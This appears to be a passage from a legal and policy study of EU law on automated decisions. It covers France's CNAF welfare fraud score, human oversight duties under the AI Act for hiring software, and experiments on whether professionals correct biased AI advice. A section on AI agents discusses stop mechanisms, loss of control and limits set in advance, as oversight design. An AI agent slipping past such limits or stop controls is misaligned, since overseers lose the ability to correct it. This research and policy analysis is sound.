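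CNAF's press kit *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) stresses that the model leaves out nationality, sex, address, earlier checks and how often people contact their office. But leaving out sex does not make the score neutral between women and men. In the older formula, which still counts until March 2027, maintenance payments in a household's income declarations multiply the odds by 1.9, and separated mothers receive such payments far more often than fathers do.

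One variable in the newer formula is hard to reconcile with people's control over their data. The formula multiplies a claimant's odds by 2.9 if she lowers the prefilled income figure in at least two quarterly declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and the fund's specialist unit has not verified the corrections. Minutes of CNAF's ethics committee (2025) record that such corrections are rare and mostly wrong, so the variable makes statistical sense. But a claimant whose employer reported her wages incorrectly has a right to have the figure corrected, and using that right can make a check more likely until the unit verifies the correction.

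An agency that looks for fraud only in poor districts will find it only there, and may take the results as proof that it chose the right districts. This objection applied to SyRI, but CNAF avoids this feedback loop because it trained its model on a random sample and does not update it with the results of later checks.

CNAF also points out that the score triggered only 166,000 of its 31.5 million checks in 2024, or less than 1 percent. That figure is a poor measure of the burden on claimants, because 92 percent of all checks were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. The score accounted for 46 percent of the 91,000 on-site checks, in which a sworn inspector may come to the claimant's home. Only 7 percent of the checks the score triggered led to a finding of fraud. CNAF says that nearly all its checks look for mistakes rather than fraud, but a claimant may not notice the difference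 during a home visit.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to stop scoring claimants. CNAF had not answered their request to stop, and its silence counted as a refusal. Their reply brief includes a claim that targeting single-parent families is sex discrimination.

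Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The coalition wants the judges to refer the case to the CJEU. It also submitted a 2025 internal CNAF study that, by the coalition's account, acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects. In its published analysis of the new model, CNAF concludes that the aim of paying the right amount justifies the model's criteria. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether CNAF has a good enough reason for the score's unequal effects on groups than about whether those effects exist.

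CNAF published the source code of the new model in the same month. This weakens any argument modelled on the SyRI case, because outsiders can now examine the variables and weights. It does not settle the discrimination claim, and it does not cover the version that the claimants originally challenged. In observations from February 2026, La Quadrature du Net told the court that CNAF had not yet answered its request for the older model. The case was still pending then, and the claimants expected a hearing that spring (Syndicat des avocats de France, *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*, 2026). In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) filed a separate lawsuit against the agreements that let the police ask benefit offices to check people.

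### Triage, suspicion and evidence

Lawyers tend to ask whether a human or a machine made the decision, which is an awkward question when the machine only chose whom to investigate. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, proposes asking what the automated step is for. Her examples come from migration and asylum, where she distinguishes three uses:

- **Automated triage** organises an authority's own work. After Brexit, for example, British software assigned residence applications to caseworkers according to their skills and experience.
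- **Automated suspicion** marks people for closer scrutiny. Another British system flagged couples as possible sham marriages, after which officials could interview them, visit their homes or delay the wedding.
- **Automated evidence** helps to prove a fact. German officials add a software estimate of an asylum seeker's dialect to the file, where it may count against the person's account of where they come from.

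SyRI and the French score are both examples of automated suspicion. The label is useful because authorities often call such systems triage, which makes them sound like office administration. Palmiotto also mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which risk assessments contributed to accusations that drove thousands of families into debt, although software did not make the final decisions.

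She concludes that automated suspicion is not a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because an official decides whether to act on it. This is less certain since the SCHUFA ruling. The Hague judges found that a risk report had a significant effect, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has applied the SCHUFA reasoning to a public agency's jobseeker scores. If an agency's score largely determines who receives a home visit, a court could treat the score as a decision. In November 2025, an ethics working group at CNAF (2025) warned of a "real risk" that the French score would be treated this way.

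CNAF argues that its inspectors choose which households to check. They work from a list in descending order of risk, but they also consider other information and plan their routes to save travel time. Suppose an inspector has a list of 1,000 households and time to visit 200, which she picks from the top 400 according to where they live. She has exercised real discretion over those 400, but the other 600 avoided a visit solely because of their scores. CNAF plans to track how many households at each score level remain unchecked after several months, which would help a court judge how much the inspectors' choice matters.

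Fundamental rights apply even if Article 22 does not. Palmiotto shows that the CJEU reviewed automated screening of air passengers without asking whether it was fully automated. The court required reliable, non-discriminatory criteria that identify people under reasonable suspicion, and individual human review before any measure against them. A benefits office would answer that the passenger cases concerned terrorism and serious crime, whereas it may check any claimant to make sure that it has paid the right amount. This distinction is reasonable when the office only asks for a payslip, but less convincing when it inspects someone's home.

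### Harm to groups and to society

A single mother visited by an inspector can judge whether the inspector was polite and the result was correct, but she cannot see how often the fund visits other people. Suppose single parents make up 15 percent of claimants and 30 percent of those visited. Even if every visit followed the rules, the unequal treatment would appear only in statistics that the fund holds.

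*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes between harm to individuals, harm to groups and harm to society. Societal harm affects interests that everyone shares, such as equality, democracy or the rule of law, and is more than the sum of individual injuries. Even people whom fraud scoring never targets have an interest in a welfare state that treats claimants equally. The Hague court raised a related concern, that people may be less willing to provide data if they do not trust the state to protect their privacy.

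Smuha argues that EU law relies too heavily on individuals to challenge such harm, when they may not know about it or may each suffer too little to justify a lawsuit. Her model is environmental law, which lets residents oppose a polluting factory without proving that it made them ill. She proposes mandatory AI impact assessments with public feedback, independent monitoring, and rights to information, participation and access to justice that do not depend on individual harm.

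One objection is that "societal harm" is vague, and that people who failed to stop a policy in parliament could use the term to challenge it in court. The SyRI judgment suggests that courts can limit this risk, because the judges left the aim of fighting fraud to the legislature and examined only the safeguards.

### What the AI Act adds

Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The French score is used to find overpayments, which the offices then reclaim, so it probably falls within this entry. The Act exempts some listed systems that merely prepare a decision, but Palmiotto points out that the exemption never covers profiling. This would weaken any argument by CNAF that the software only selects files and that officials decide on repayment.

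The AI Act treats fraud detection unevenly. The Annex III entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, but the entry on public benefits does not. A recital also excludes systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the law enforcement category. The same data analysis might therefore count as high-risk at a benefits office but not at a tax office.

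CNAF could also argue that its model is not AI under the Act. The model uses logistic regression, as in the phone contract example, and the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines place some uses of that method outside the Act. But the model learned its weights from data and makes predictions about individual households, which is close to the Act's core definition of AI. If courts accepted CNAF's argument, an agency could avoid the high-risk rules by choosing a simple model, even though it affects claimants in the same way as a complex one.

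If the Act applies, it adds four things:

- **An impact assessment.** Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems in Annex III. They have to name the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints.
- **A public register.** Public authorities must register their use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment.
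- **Notice.** Deployers must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system that makes or assists decisions about them.
- **Complaints.** Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, without having suffered harm.

Article 27 comes closest to Smuha's proposal, because it requires the agency to consider affected groups before anyone complains. But the agency carries out the assessment itself and must send the results to the authority, which does not have to approve them. The Act also sets no level of unequal impact at which the agency must abandon the system. A recital suggests consulting the groups concerned, but the Act does not require it. Dutch residents could at least have learned from the register that SyRI existed and what risks the government saw in it. The register would add little for the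 French score, because CNAF has already published the variables and weights.

Claimants get none of this until the postponed high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed until August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use by the starting date, unless their design changes significantly. The ban on social scoring already applies, but it covers only scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context. CNAF uses benefit data to check benefits, so the ban is unlikely to help.

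### Who may act for a group

| Route | Who can use it | Use against a welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| Article 80(1) GDPR | A qualifying non-profit body that an affected person has authorised | Possible, but someone must first know that she is affected |
| Article 80(2) GDPR | A qualifying non-profit body without such authorisation | Possible where national law allows it |
| Article 85 AI Act | Any person or organisation | A complaint only, with no express right to a decision |
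| EU directive on representative actions | Designated consumer organisations | Generally none, because the directive covers traders |
| National court procedures | Associations that meet national conditions | Used in both the Dutch and the French case |

Article 80(2) of the GDPR fits hidden selection best because it lets associations act without authorisation from the people affected, if the member state allows it. In a 2022 case between Meta and the German consumer federation vzbv, the CJEU held that such an association can refer to a group of people and does not have to identify a particular victim. In the SyRI case, the Hague court admitted several associations under Dutch civil law but rejected the claims of two individual writers as inadmissible, so it would not have ruled on the system without the associations.

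Defenders of the GDPR can fairly say that it was never meant to rely on individual rights alone. Article 35 requires controllers to assess the impact of high-risk processing before it starts and to seek the views of those affected "where appropriate". If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing without waiting for a complaint, as Austria's did with the jobseeker model. On this view, a claimant who never learns her score is still protected, because other people are responsible for checking the system on her behalf.

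How well this works depends on the quality of those checks. The Dutch State had carried out one impact assessment for the SyRI legislation, before the GDPR took effect, and argued that individual projects needed none. The court did not accept this argument without a better explanation. CNAF prepared an assessment for its 2026 model, but the GDPR does not require controllers to publish these assessments. An association may therefore have to go to court to find out whether the agency considered the group it represents.

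## A hiring tool under the AI Act: oversight as a design duty

A claimant who never learns her fraud score depends on other people to notice when it is wrong. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the deployer to appoint people to oversee the software and the provider to design it so that they can notice errors. The same rules cover employers that use software to sort job applications.

The software company in the earlier example (the provider) sells a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants by how well they suit a vacancy. The bank (the deployer) advertises a post, receives 400 applications and uses the program to rank them. One applicant spent six years caring for her father. The program ranks her 310th, and the bank rejects her.

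### Which hiring tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists recruitment software, including programs that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format;
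- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of an interview report;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare an assessment, for example by translating certificates.

The provider decides for itself whether its product qualifies. It must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, reduced the information required in this entry but kept the duty to register. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, considers the test of "material" influence subjective and warns that companies could use it to avoid the high-risk rules.

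This matters less for ranking software, because a listed system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The bank's program evaluates how well each applicant would suit the job, which is profiling. It therefore stays high-risk even if the provider describes the ranking as only preparatory. A program that only checks whether applicants have uploaded a required certificate is much more likely to qualify for the exemption.

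The bank also cannot avoid the AI Act's rules by adding a human reviewer, as it might under Article 22 of the GDPR. Angene (2026) tells employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final one.

### What the provider has to build

Article 14(1) contains the main duty, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

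Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. For a CV-ranking program, the main risk is discrimination, and an obvious misuse is to invite the top 20 applicants without opening any other file.

Under the third paragraph, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

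The fourth paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The Act does not specify what they mean for a hiring tool, so the examples here are only possibilities.

| The overseer must be able to | Possible feature of the ranking program |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning when an unusual share of applicants with foreign degrees ends up near the bottom |
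| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the CV first and the rank only after the recruiter has noted an opinion |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that the score measures similarity to people the bank hired before, not future performance |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control that moves an applicant up the list or sorts the applications alphabetically |
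| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A button that halts the ranking and holds back unsent rejection letters |

The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Job applicants have no comparable guarantee of confirmation by even one person.

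The provider must give the overseer these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it assesses its own compliance. According to the July amendment, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessment bodies. The software company can therefore fulfil Article 14 with a well-designed screen, even if the bank's recruiter ignores every warning on it.

### What the employer has to do

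Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system endangers fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority.

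Scholars disagree about whether this obliges the bank to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the provider must design for oversight and explain how to do it, but the deployer only has to appoint competent people and observe the system. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) read Article 26 as making deployers responsible for the organisational side of oversight, and Levitina also thinks that deployers must implement the measures.

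The stricter reading fits the text better. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the instructions. Article 26(3) leaves the bank free to organise its own resources, but that freedom is for the purpose of "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider".

Even so, the bank's duty is only as demanding as the instructions. If they require the recruiter to spend at least five minutes on each application, 400 applications take more than 33 hours, and the bank has little reason to buy the program. A competing provider that recommends only "appropriate review" in its instructions will find it easier to sell its product.

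The bank must also inform people. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Applicants are not yet workers, but Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Levitina points out that this duty goes further than the GDPR's requirement to inform people about automated decisions, because it applies even when a human decides.

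According to a recital, the notice should also describe the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation under Article 86. The woman ranked 310th would then know that software had influenced her rejection and that she could ask how.

### Four hundred applications in eight hours

The bank gives its recruiter one eight-hour working day for the 400 applications, which leaves 72 seconds for each if he takes no breaks. He can skim a CV in that time, but he can hardly read a covering letter, notice that the program has treated six years of caregiving as unemployment and decide what to do about it.

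He can also divide the eight hours unequally:

| Plan | Top 40 applicants | Other 360 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 72 seconds each | 72 seconds each |
| Shortlist only | 12 minutes each | No time |
| Shortlist and sample | 5 minutes each | 5 minutes each for 56 applicants drawn at random, no time for the other 304 |

The bank probably bought the program so that the recruiter could read only the shortlist. The ranking alone then eliminates the other 360 applicants. Under the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling, those rejections look like solely automated decisions, however carefully the recruiter reads the shortlist.

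The plan with a random sample is better at revealing errors in the program. Suppose the program has wrongly placed 18 suitable people among the lower 360. The sample will contain about three of them on average, and has a roughly 95 percent chance of containing at least one. If the recruiter notices that the suitable people in the sample all took career breaks, he can search the remaining applications for others like them and report the fault to the provider. If he sees no pattern, he finds about three of the suitable people and rejects the other 15.

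Yet under this plan, the recruiter has only a 16 percent chance of drawing the application of the woman ranked 310th. Overseeing the program well and giving each applicant a fair hearing are different aims, and eight hours is not enough time for both.

The AI Act does not define "effective" oversight or set a minimum time for it. Someone who wants to challenge the bank's timetable can best rely on the word "support" in Article 26(2), which can reasonably include enough hours to do the work. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a general standard under which an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They concede that a threshold is hard to set when nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough". Setting one is especially hard in hiring, because the bank never finds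 out how well the people it rejected would have worked.

If many employers buy the same program, it can reject the same applicant for the same reason each time. Hurried recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one of them overlooks may impress another. The bank could fairly reply that its recruiters also skimmed CVs before it had any software, but that only answers someone who compares the program with an ideal recruiter.

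### Who is liable for a wrongful rejection

The AI Act allows fines against companies but does not compensate applicants such as the rejected woman. A provider that breaches its duties, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

For damages, she has to rely on other laws. If the ranking disadvantages people with care duties, and most of them are women, she may have a claim against the bank for indirect sex discrimination. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to disprove it. She can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if the bank broke that law, for example by letting the program reject her without a valid exception, and she suffered damage as a result.

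The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, is unlikely to help. It treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a missed job. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove their case.

The division of duties also lets each company blame the other. The software company can argue that the bank gave its recruiter too little time, the bank can argue that nothing on the screen warned the recruiter about career breaks, and both may be right. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. On their view, both companies could owe the woman a full account of what happened. This moral principle is attractive, but it does not determine which company has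 to pay her.

### A gate or a switch

The Uber and Austrian cases depended on how much a human contributed to a decision. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires something different, and they use a gate and a switch to explain the difference.

A recruiter takes part in every decision if the hiring program cannot send a rejection until he clicks "confirm". If the program instead sends all rejections at six o'clock unless he stops it, he is outside the process but can still change or halt it.

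The test in Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, is whether a human took part in the decision, so having someone approve each decision satisfies it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux conclude that Article 14 may therefore protect people better. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" 400 times in an hour spends nine seconds on each applicant and is unlikely to catch any mistakes. An overseer who tests samples, looks for patterns and can stop the program might prevent many wrongful rejections without approving individual decisions.

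This argument works best against a literal reading of Article 22, because the regulators' guidelines and the Amsterdam court already require more than a click of approval. Still, the distinction shows a weakness of case-by-case review. A recruiter who looks at one application at a time may find each low rank plausible and never notice that the program marks down nearly everyone who has cared for a relative.

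For the applicant, the main objection to Article 14 is that it gives her no right to a human decision. Baum and colleagues, citing Melanie Fink's commentary on the article and other works, treat oversight as a way to reduce risk while a system is running. The bank could let the program reject 360 people automatically, under a well-trained overseer with a working stop button, and still satisfy Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR would prohibit those rejections or, under the contract and consent exceptions, let the applicant demand that a person look at her case.

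She also has no direct way to enforce Article 14. She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but even a successful complaint would not entitle her to a second reading of her application.

The objection is sound, but it supports keeping both rules rather than preferring Article 22. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so the bank has to comply with both. Article 14 is better suited to finding a fault that affects many applicants, while Article 22 is better suited to helping one applicant whose circumstances the program could not take into account.

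Giving one person both tasks creates a further difficulty. The bank's recruiter needs the program to get through his day, and he is also supposed to judge whether it works properly. Baum and Laux recommend two safeguards that the AI Act does not require: a review of the overall results by someone independent, and software that shows where the recruiter's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

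### Nobody has to test the overseer

The Act regulates how well the software works in much more detail than how well a person oversees it. The provider must test the program's accuracy, but the bank does not have to measure how many errors its recruiter catches. Levitina therefore warns that the requirements of competence and training may have no practical effect.

Levitina proposes that deployers set standards for their overseers and assess them regularly as part of the fundamental rights impact assessment. The present Act provides no basis for applying this proposal to a private employer. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that employment systems do not in themselves trigger such an assessment, although a public body that hires staff with the same program would have to carry one out. The bank might still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and Levitina would include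 the reviewers in that assessment too.

She wants overseers to show integrity, sound moral judgement and benevolence, but no employer can measure benevolence reliably, and a bank could use such a criterion to remove a recruiter who overrides the program too often. It would be more practical to insert test applications with known ranking errors and count how many of those errors the recruiter finds.

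Automation bias shows how responsibility is divided, since the software company can put a warning on the screen, but only the bank can give the recruiter more than 72 seconds. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act for requiring providers to make overseers aware of the bias while paying too little attention to design and context as its causes.

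The records the Act requires may not reveal poor oversight either. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the *system* was functioning. A log could meet this definition without recording whether the recruiter opened the woman's CV.

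Levitina also calls for protection against retaliation. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but a recruiter who only overrides a ranking has not reported a breach. He also lacks the explicit protection that the Platform Work Directive now gives to those who oversee platform workers.

Defenders of the Act can answer that its vagueness is deliberate. Article 14 has to cover exam scoring and medical devices as well as recruitment, and no single number of minutes would suit them all. EU product laws usually state a general requirement and leave the details to technical standards. This is a good defence if the standards arrive in time and address the right people.

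### Standards and guidelines in December 2026

A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the AI Act's standards and have fallen behind. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. One of these measures is to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts.

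The first finished standard covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to organise its compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It can help the software company assign responsibilities and keep its procedures in order, but human oversight has a separate standard.

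That standard, prEN 18229-3, went out as a draft for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the text as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and not specific to any sector. It is therefore likely to help the software company more than the bank, and unlikely to settle how many applications a recruiter can properly assess in a day. The companion standard on logging is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the rules for hiring tools take effect.

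Gardhouse and colleagues have a more basic concern about who writes the standards. Members of the drafting committee come largely from industry, so the companies subject to Article 14 help decide what it means. A recruiter's workload and an applicant's right to equal treatment are not purely technical questions, even though the engineers who build these systems know best what is technically possible.

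The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also came late, appearing on 19 May, three and a half months after the Act's deadline. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, explains that the part on Annex III gives examples of systems that are high-risk, systems that are not, and systems that qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. Interested parties could comment until 23 June. The guidelines help the software company classify its program, but they do not explain how the bank should oversee it. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission would supplement them with further guidelines on compliance.

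### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties would have applied to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses listed in Annex III, and by a year to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

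The regulation's preamble justifies the delay on the grounds that standards and guidance were lacking, member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. This argument is strong for the software company, which would have had to design oversight features without knowing what a standard would require, and perhaps rebuild them a year later.

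The argument is weaker for the bank, which can train a recruiter, authorize him to override the ranking and tell applicants about the program without waiting for a technical standard. The legislators could have postponed only the design requirements, but they postponed the bank's duties too. The GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

For some hiring tools, the delay may last much longer. Article 111(2) generally exempts a high-risk system from the Act's rules if it was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the 2026 regulation, one lawfully sold unit is enough to bring later units of the same type and model within this grace period. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Software companies update their products often,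 so the exemption may end sooner, but they will have a reason to argue that each update is minor.

The regulation also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which covers every AI system and has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "support the development" of it and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples, and a board of member-state representatives must recommend common objectives.

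According to the preamble, the old duty was a burden on smaller companies and did not suit every type of business. That is plausible for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. A recruiter who uses software to reject people needs firmer requirements, and Article 26 still contains them. But until December 2027, the bank only has to meet the softer duty in Article 4.

A new Article 4a could improve oversight by allowing deployers as well as providers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The bank could test whether the program gives lower ranks to applicants of a particular ethnic origin. It would have to protect the data and delete them afterwards. Article 4a only permits deployers to run such tests, so the bank can choose not to.

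### When the tool becomes an agent

A ranked list has no effect until the recruiter acts on it. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, using other software and acting with little supervision. Suppose the bank replaces its ranking program with an agent that reads applications, looks up public profiles, emails questions to applicants, arranges interviews and rejects the remaining candidates. If the agent takes 12 steps per applicant, the recruiter has eight hours to check 4,800 steps, or six seconds for each.

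Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to achieve over agents. The overseer has to understand in real time what the system is doing and be able to stop it in a safe state. An automatic stop works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it. Reversing an action requires an earlier state the system can return to. If the agent asks an applicant's current employer for a reference, the employer learns that she wants to leave, and stopping the agent afterwards cannot undo that.

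The provider may also lack the information it needs. Many agents run on a general-purpose model from another company, and Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure duties for model providers too general to support close oversight. The code of practice for such models lists loss of control as a systemic risk but gives little specific guidance on preventing it. Close oversight also creates a commercial problem, because a bank that checks every step loses most of the time it hoped to save.

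Baum and colleagues propose that people set the limits before the agent starts. They call the result a normative agenda, by which they mean a structured set of rules, values and conditions for handing a case back to a human. For the bank's agent, it might include these instructions:

- never contact an applicant's current employer;
- do not count years spent caring for a relative against anyone;
- ask the recruiter before rejecting a person who meets the formal requirements;
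- pause if the rejection rate for applicants with career breaks rises well above the average.

The agent works within these limits. Afterwards, the recruiter examines its records and revises the limits for the next vacancy. This review matters because some harms only become visible over many steps. For example, an agent might offer interviews only during school hours and lose many applicants who are parents, even though no single choice looks wrong.

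Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14. Inspectable records help people monitor the agent, clearly stated reasons help them interpret its output, and revisable limits and automatic safeguards help them override or stop it. Their comparison leaves out awareness of automation bias, one of the five abilities. This omission is significant because a recruiter who has written careful rules may trust the agent more and check it less.

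They acknowledge a similar danger, which they call the illusion of control. A bank could produce an impressive agenda and regular inspection reports without changing anything the agent does. Limits set in advance also depend on foresight. The rule about caring for relatives protects the woman in the example only if someone at the bank thought of it, or discovered the problem when an earlier applicant lost out.

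A careful deployer's legal position is also uncertain. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing a detailed agenda could count as a substantial modification under Article 25, which would make the bank the provider. If it did, the bank would have a reason to set fewer limits on its agent.

Setting limits in advance is still more realistic than asking a recruiter to follow 4,800 steps. But Baum and colleagues say that, judging by the record so far, current agents do not meet the conditions the proposal depends on. They recommend postponing the use of a high-risk agent until it can meet those conditions, if effective oversight requires them. The bank could follow that advice by letting the agent schedule interviews and leaving rejections to recruiters.

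## Experiments in lending and hiring: whether overseers correct the machine

Giving the bank's recruiter more than 72 seconds per application helps the applicants only if he uses the time to find the program's mistakes. Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act are both based on the assumption that a person who reviews a machine's output can correct it. Researchers have tested this by giving people good and bad machine advice and recording how they respond.

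### Two kinds of advice for 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran one of these tests with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They managed 61 on average. In the second, which stood in for a loan, they imagined receiving 100 points that grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. They chose to repay 108 points on average. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

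The team then trained two AI systems for each sector on these results. The discriminatory system used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The fair system left both out, which reduced accuracy from about 91 or 92 percent to just under 85.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 had advice from the discriminatory one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose solved more sums or repaid more. The researchers also told those with the discriminatory system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, which is a clearer warning than recruiters usually get at work.

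### Advice that people mostly ignored

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other on a five-grade scale, the professionals chose the higher-rated one only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers they chose | 109 | 107 | 110 |
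| Points repaid if they had followed the AI | – | 115 | 120 |
| Sums solved by the people they hired | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums solved if they had followed the AI | – | 61 | 65 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection. The AI's advice did not improve their results, although following it would have. How much it would have helped is uncertain, because the researchers trained the systems on the same pool of applicants and did not test them on a separate group.

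The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women over otherwise comparable men, by roughly 54 to 46. The fair system removed this preference. The discriminatory one moved choices towards men and Germans, but the study's publications disagree about how far. One chapter of the report says it reduced the disadvantage for men. The report's summary and the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) say it created a disadvantage for women. The reversal is clearest among male professionals.

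The fair system did not remove every bias either. German professionals who used it still favoured Germans over Italians.

The study also tested a theory by the economist T. A. Khan that a fair system can make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a recruiter hires a woman only if she scores at least two points higher than the competing man, and their true scores are 7 and 6. A recruiter with accurate advice rejects her. One who has to guess might wrongly estimate their scores at 8 and 5 and hire her. The experiment found no sign of this effect. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

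The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is fair, but it does not mean that the professionals obeyed the machine. The conference paper attributes the results to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would help, rather than to automation bias. The professionals did not reject bad advice more often than good advice, so their rejections were not useful as oversight.

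### What the professionals said afterwards

The professionals rated the two systems as equally fair in a questionnaire, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An employer therefore cannot judge how well its overseers work by asking them.

The researchers interviewed 13 participants, seven of whom also joined group workshops. Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they tended to side with the company. One of them said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

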